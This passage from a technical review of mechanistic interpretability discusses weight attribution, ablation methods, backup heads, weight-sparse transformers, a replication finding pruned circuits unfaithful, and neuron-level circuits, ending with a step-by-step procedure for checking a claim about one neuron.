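The case against better filters isn't settled, because the estimate of the limit comes from removing one weight at a time. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model and learned jointly which weights to keep. Their method gives each virtual weight a score. At every training step, it picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k weights with the highest scores, fades out the others, and then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because k varies, the resulting ranking should work for any number of weights.

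This ranking was much better than size, ERA or TWERA at identifying the real weights. It even put the interference weights in a useful order, and removing some of them lowered the network's loss below that of the intact network. But the toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, and Arora and colleagues didn't include Fisher effectiveness in the comparison. Applying the method to the language model's 331 million weights would show whether choosing weights jointly leaves a much sparser model.

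The present basis is also open to doubt. Turner and colleagues say that several of their transcoder features respond to unrelated things and that the four attention heads probably do too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are imperfect copies of single neurons, and it doubts that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among the neurons of one layer. It advises against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron in the layer, and the one-layer model's transcoder has exactly four. Parameter decomposition uses different units, but they also communicate through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them.

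The size of weights can be more informative when the units are much larger. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated the composition score for every pair of components in seven models and compared each score with its exact chance level. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits, although Wang had not specifically searched for them. Wang also grouped heads by the strength of their connections. One group contained all five of a model's induction heads, and removing it reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. Yamagiwa and colleagues got a weaker result with the raw composition score.

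A score for two heads summarizes whole matrices, so the leak between any two particular tokens barely affects it. The score is also much less informative, because it doesn't show which tokens the heads exchange information about. Wang points out that the map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on real text.

### Gating, depth and longer training

The one-layer model lacks most of what makes current models hard to interpret, including a gated MLP. In a gated layer, every token would have two weights into each neuron, one for the gate reading and one for the in reading, and the effect of each weight would depend on the other reading. Suppose a token adds 3 to a gate reading that is already positive. The neuron's activation then changes by about 3 times the in reading, which is positive in some texts, negative in others and close to zero in many. The weight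 could therefore look unhelpful when its effect is averaged over text, even if it were essential in one kind of context.

A transcoder would hide this problem, because each of its features has one reading vector whatever kind of layer it imitates. The same six families would then describe a gated one-layer model, but only through the transcoder's substitute for the gating. Anything the substitute missed would go into the error term, which the measurements leave out.

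In a deeper model, a feature's output goes to later heads and features as well as to the logits, so a weight's effect on the predictions has no simple formula. Normalization would make every weight's effect vary with the scale of the residual stream. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that effectiveness and helpfulness don't scale well to the largest models, except for weights that go directly to the logits. They suggest further developing scores that take little compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

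The model was also trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling at the end, which could affect how much interference it contains. Olah and colleagues found that undertrained toy models looked more like the language models they had studied before, while the interference weights in a fully trained toy model had a more regular structure. Repeating the measurements on later versions of the same one-layer model would show whether weights such as "IN" to "utions" shrink with more training or persist because the stream is narrow.

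## Testing whether a traced circuit is the one the model uses

A small part of a model can reproduce a behaviour even if the whole model produces it in a different way. This is the main obstacle to top-down tracing, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else and checking that the behaviour remains.

Suppose three components, A, B and C, contribute to the difference between the logits of two answers. B and C cancel on every input, so the model's preference always comes from A.

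| Prompts | A | B | C | Full model | B alone | Model without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tracing | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other prompts | −4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | −8 |

B looks both sufficient and necessary on the prompts used for tracing, because B alone matches the full model there and removing B destroys the preference. The mistake shows only on other prompts, where the full model prefers the other answer and B alone doesn't.

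Researchers usually score a circuit on both counts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the formulas

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(model without the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as a difference between two logits, and "none" means that every candidate component has been ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. On the first row of the table, B gets a perfect score on both.

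### What to put in place of a removed component

To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its output with something. Suppose a component writes 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and each is equally common. Here is what happens to a sentence with a plural subject:

| Method | Replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −11 |
| Mean ablation | the average, 10 | −1 |
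| Resampling ablation | the value from a random other text, 9 or 11 | −2 or 0 |
| Activation patching | the value from the same sentence with a singular subject, 9 | −2 |

Zero ablation removes the constant 10 as well as the information about the subject. Later components may rely on that constant, so the model can break for reasons unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the result depends on which texts the researcher averages over, and the average may be a value the component never produces. Resampling uses only real values, but it pushes the model towards the output that fits the other text. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose a fourth replacement, the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss, and found smaller circuits with lower loss this way.

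Activation patching, the method used to find the " an" neuron, identifies only what matters to the difference between two prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two directions of patching. Noising puts a value from the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt, to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising, used in the apple and lemon experiment, puts an original value into the altered run, to test whether the component is sufficient.

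Patching can't detect anything that is the same in both prompts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has to remember whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. If both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs it to look up the type. In their early experiments, good scores were easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits found with patching were less satisfying to read.

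The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a case, in one layer of one model, where the two methods gave different heads as the source of an autoencoder feature. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ and argues that the ablation determines the task being tested. For the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation tests what the model needs to complete it from scratch, while mean ablation over similar sentences tests what the model needs once it is already going to output a name.

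Keeping only a circuit and removing it can also give conflicting evidence about its importance. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how Llama-3B handles low-resource languages, zero-ablated all heads outside a selected set. On several languages, keeping a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" preserved accuracy better than keeping the traced circuit, yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the ablation had removed interfering heads, or that other heads were doing the same job.

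### Backup components

Redundancy can also make an important component look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help to write "Mary" at the end of the Mary and John sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

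A completely dormant backup has no effect when a researcher ablates it in the intact model, so that test can't distinguish it from a component with no role at all. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows:

score of u = (effect of removing u after the main heads) − (effect of removing u alone)

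The method measures both effects with the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, as in the work on interference weights. A ranking that placed every backup above every other head would score 1, and chance would be 0.5. This method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Someone must still specify the main heads, so the method would not find a backup for an unknown component.

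Previous-token heads may be redundant, since several heads in a layer can attend to recent tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites a finding by Voita and colleagues that heads attending strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important by ablation. Those heads could do little for the task, or other heads could do the same thing, and removing heads one at a time can't show which explanation is right.

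### The choice of prompts

Circuits traced on two sets of prompts may look different even when the model does the same thing on both. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each token was in the training data and added a mixed set. For each of these five sets, they traced three circuits in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

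The circuits looked specialized, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. The tracing algorithm removes one connection at a time, so when two routes are interchangeable, which one it keeps depends on small accidents. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure.

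The same paper also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look much better than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the algorithm rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Training a model with most weights at zero

If ordinary models have too many interchangeable routes, researchers can train a model that has few. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

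They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a block reads or writes. The pruning algorithm learns an on-or-off mask for each node and fixes each node it switches off at its average value over the training data.

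The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the sign to the last position. The sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

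The head's query seemed to be constant, regardless of the last token. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across all the training data. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant query is therefore a good approximation, though not a perfect one.

Another circuit tracks a variable's type in a way close to induction. A head that attends to recent tokens copies the variable's name onto the token where the code sets its value. Later, a second head uses key composition, as in induction, to search for that name, but it retrieves the type instead of a next token.

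The strongest evidence comes from a bracket-counting circuit, because it predicted the model's mistakes. The model chooses whether to end a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If each bracket counts as 1, two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as a single bracket in 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full, unpruned model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which suggests they use a similar method.

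At equal training loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on the circuit's task. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Making a model sparser at a fixed size made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Wider models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match frontier models.

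To learn about existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside a dense one and learned maps between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapping that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. A test on a different task worked less well.

### A small circuit that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained three sparse models and one dense model on simple English stories, all with two layers. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and on the third, two of them did. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits matched the models.

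The first test used a nonsense task. The model normally continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", but Drori used the pruning algorithm to find a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. The model had never learned this rule, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

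Pruning could also remove attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and it works only because the remaining value nodes are nearly inactive on everything except names. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one, and another detected questions only after pruning.

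The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pruning data paired only names of opposite gender, so a circuit could find the pronoun from the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on reversal. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used reversal and got the same-gender sentences completely wrong.

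Normalization explains part of this. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the right answer and the stream has length 20, so the answer's share after normalization is 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of those nodes and shrinks the stream to length 2, the share is still 0.5. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the divisor doesn't fully solve the problem, because circuits from the larger of two models then generalized better to same-gender sentences, but those from the smaller one generalized worse.

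Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones at around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter, apparently from the original team, replied that in their experiments zero ablation generally gave larger circuits, and called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, blames cancellation like that in the opening example, arguing that with enough nodes to delete, a search can find a set whose effects offset each other to give any answer. They suggest using the adversarial ablation from that work. In the opening example, an adversary could keep B, switch C back on and leave A off, which would lower the score from 4 to 0.

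The critique concerns pruning, and Drori says it has little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. It also doesn't refute every circuit that Gao and colleagues described. The bracket circuit correctly predicted how the full model would fail on new inputs, which the reversal circuits couldn't do. The average 16-fold reduction is less secure, because it counts nodes and connections without testing each circuit this way. Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which an irrelevant node's value should be replaceable with any value it takes on the training data.

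*Circuit Condensation* (2026) produces small circuits by repeatedly cutting a model's weakest connections for a behaviour and training a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the remaining connections. The resulting circuit is small enough to test every subset of its parts, but it describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Circuits made of single neurons

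Most work on circuits in larger models has used features from sparse autoencoders because researchers assumed a circuit of neurons would be far too large. Arora and colleagues found that two choices in earlier comparisons caused much of the difference in size between the two kinds of circuit.

The earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons, but these are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning of their own. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before W_out, which in a gated layer are the products σ(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x), and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

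The other change was how they estimated each neuron's importance. Integrated Gradients, the usual method, averages the gradient over several steps between an altered prompt and the original. RelP takes one backward pass through a simplified model in which the attention weights, the normalization divisor and the curved part of the gate function are fixed at their current values. It also halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. If a neuron's gate function gives 3 and its in reading is 2, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each factor 3, so the total matches the activation.

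They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence templates such as "The athlete that the managers like". They used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They measured the logit difference between the two verb forms with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching autoencoder features. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. The connections were much less compact, and keeping 80% of the behaviour took around 100,000 of them.

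The researchers also traced how the chat version of the same Llama model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23, in six groups, whose automatic descriptions fitted steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, but suppressing the group for the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

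This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read gated neurons directly, because a neuron has exact gate, in and out vectors, while an autoencoder feature is an approximation that leaves some error. But the importance score doesn't replace reading those vectors. When there is no altered prompt for comparison, the halving rule splits the credit equally between the gate and in readings, even if one of them is the same on every text. The sign of the activation also matters, because a negative activation makes the out vector push the stream in reverse. Arora and colleagues mark 13 of the 23 neurons with a minus, apparently for negative activations.

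*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested how general such circuits are by tracing a separate one for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. When the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, typically 78% to 89% of an example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half the examples. When the units were neurons, the figure was about 4%. Yet neuron circuits were specific to their task, while removing the heads and blocks for one task damaged other tasks almost as much. The choice of neurons also depended on the method, as only 16% of those chosen by either Integrated Gradients or RelP were chosen by both. The few hundred neurons found for one template are therefore good candidates for study, but a neuron's role in one sentence may reveal little about its role in the next.

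### Checking a claim about one neuron

Suppose a researcher thinks a gated neuron detects "New York", as in the constructed example where the gate vector reads "York" and the in vector reads "New" through a previous-token head. The results above suggest the following procedure.

1. Predict from the weights. Calculate the token lists for both reading vectors, for the current token and through the head, and write down the expected activations before running the model: large for "New York", zero for "of York" and slightly negative for "New Jersey".

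2. Test on fresh text, including ordinary passages and not just the strongest activations. Count how often the neuron misses "New York" and how often it fires on something else. If "York" follows "New" once in 20,000 tokens, and the neuron fires on 90% of those cases and on 0.1% of all other tokens, only about 4% of its activations are on "New York".

3. Ablate the neuron. Replace its activation with the mean, then with its value from a matching text such as "of York", and measure the logit of "City" as well as the loss. Do the same to random neurons from the same layer for comparison. If little changes, remove the other neurons that promote "City" and try again, since one of them may be a backup. Removing only the "New York" part of a reading vector, as in the ROTATE experiments, can show whether the neuron has other jobs.

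4. Look for cases the reading missed. Go through moderate and negative activations, and use the weights to construct texts that should fool the neuron, such as one where another token scores as highly as "New" through the head. Try other spellings, a line break between the two words, and texts where the head attends elsewhere. If the neuron also fires on "New Orleans" or stays silent on "NEW YORK", narrow the claim and test the new version on text that played no part in correcting it.
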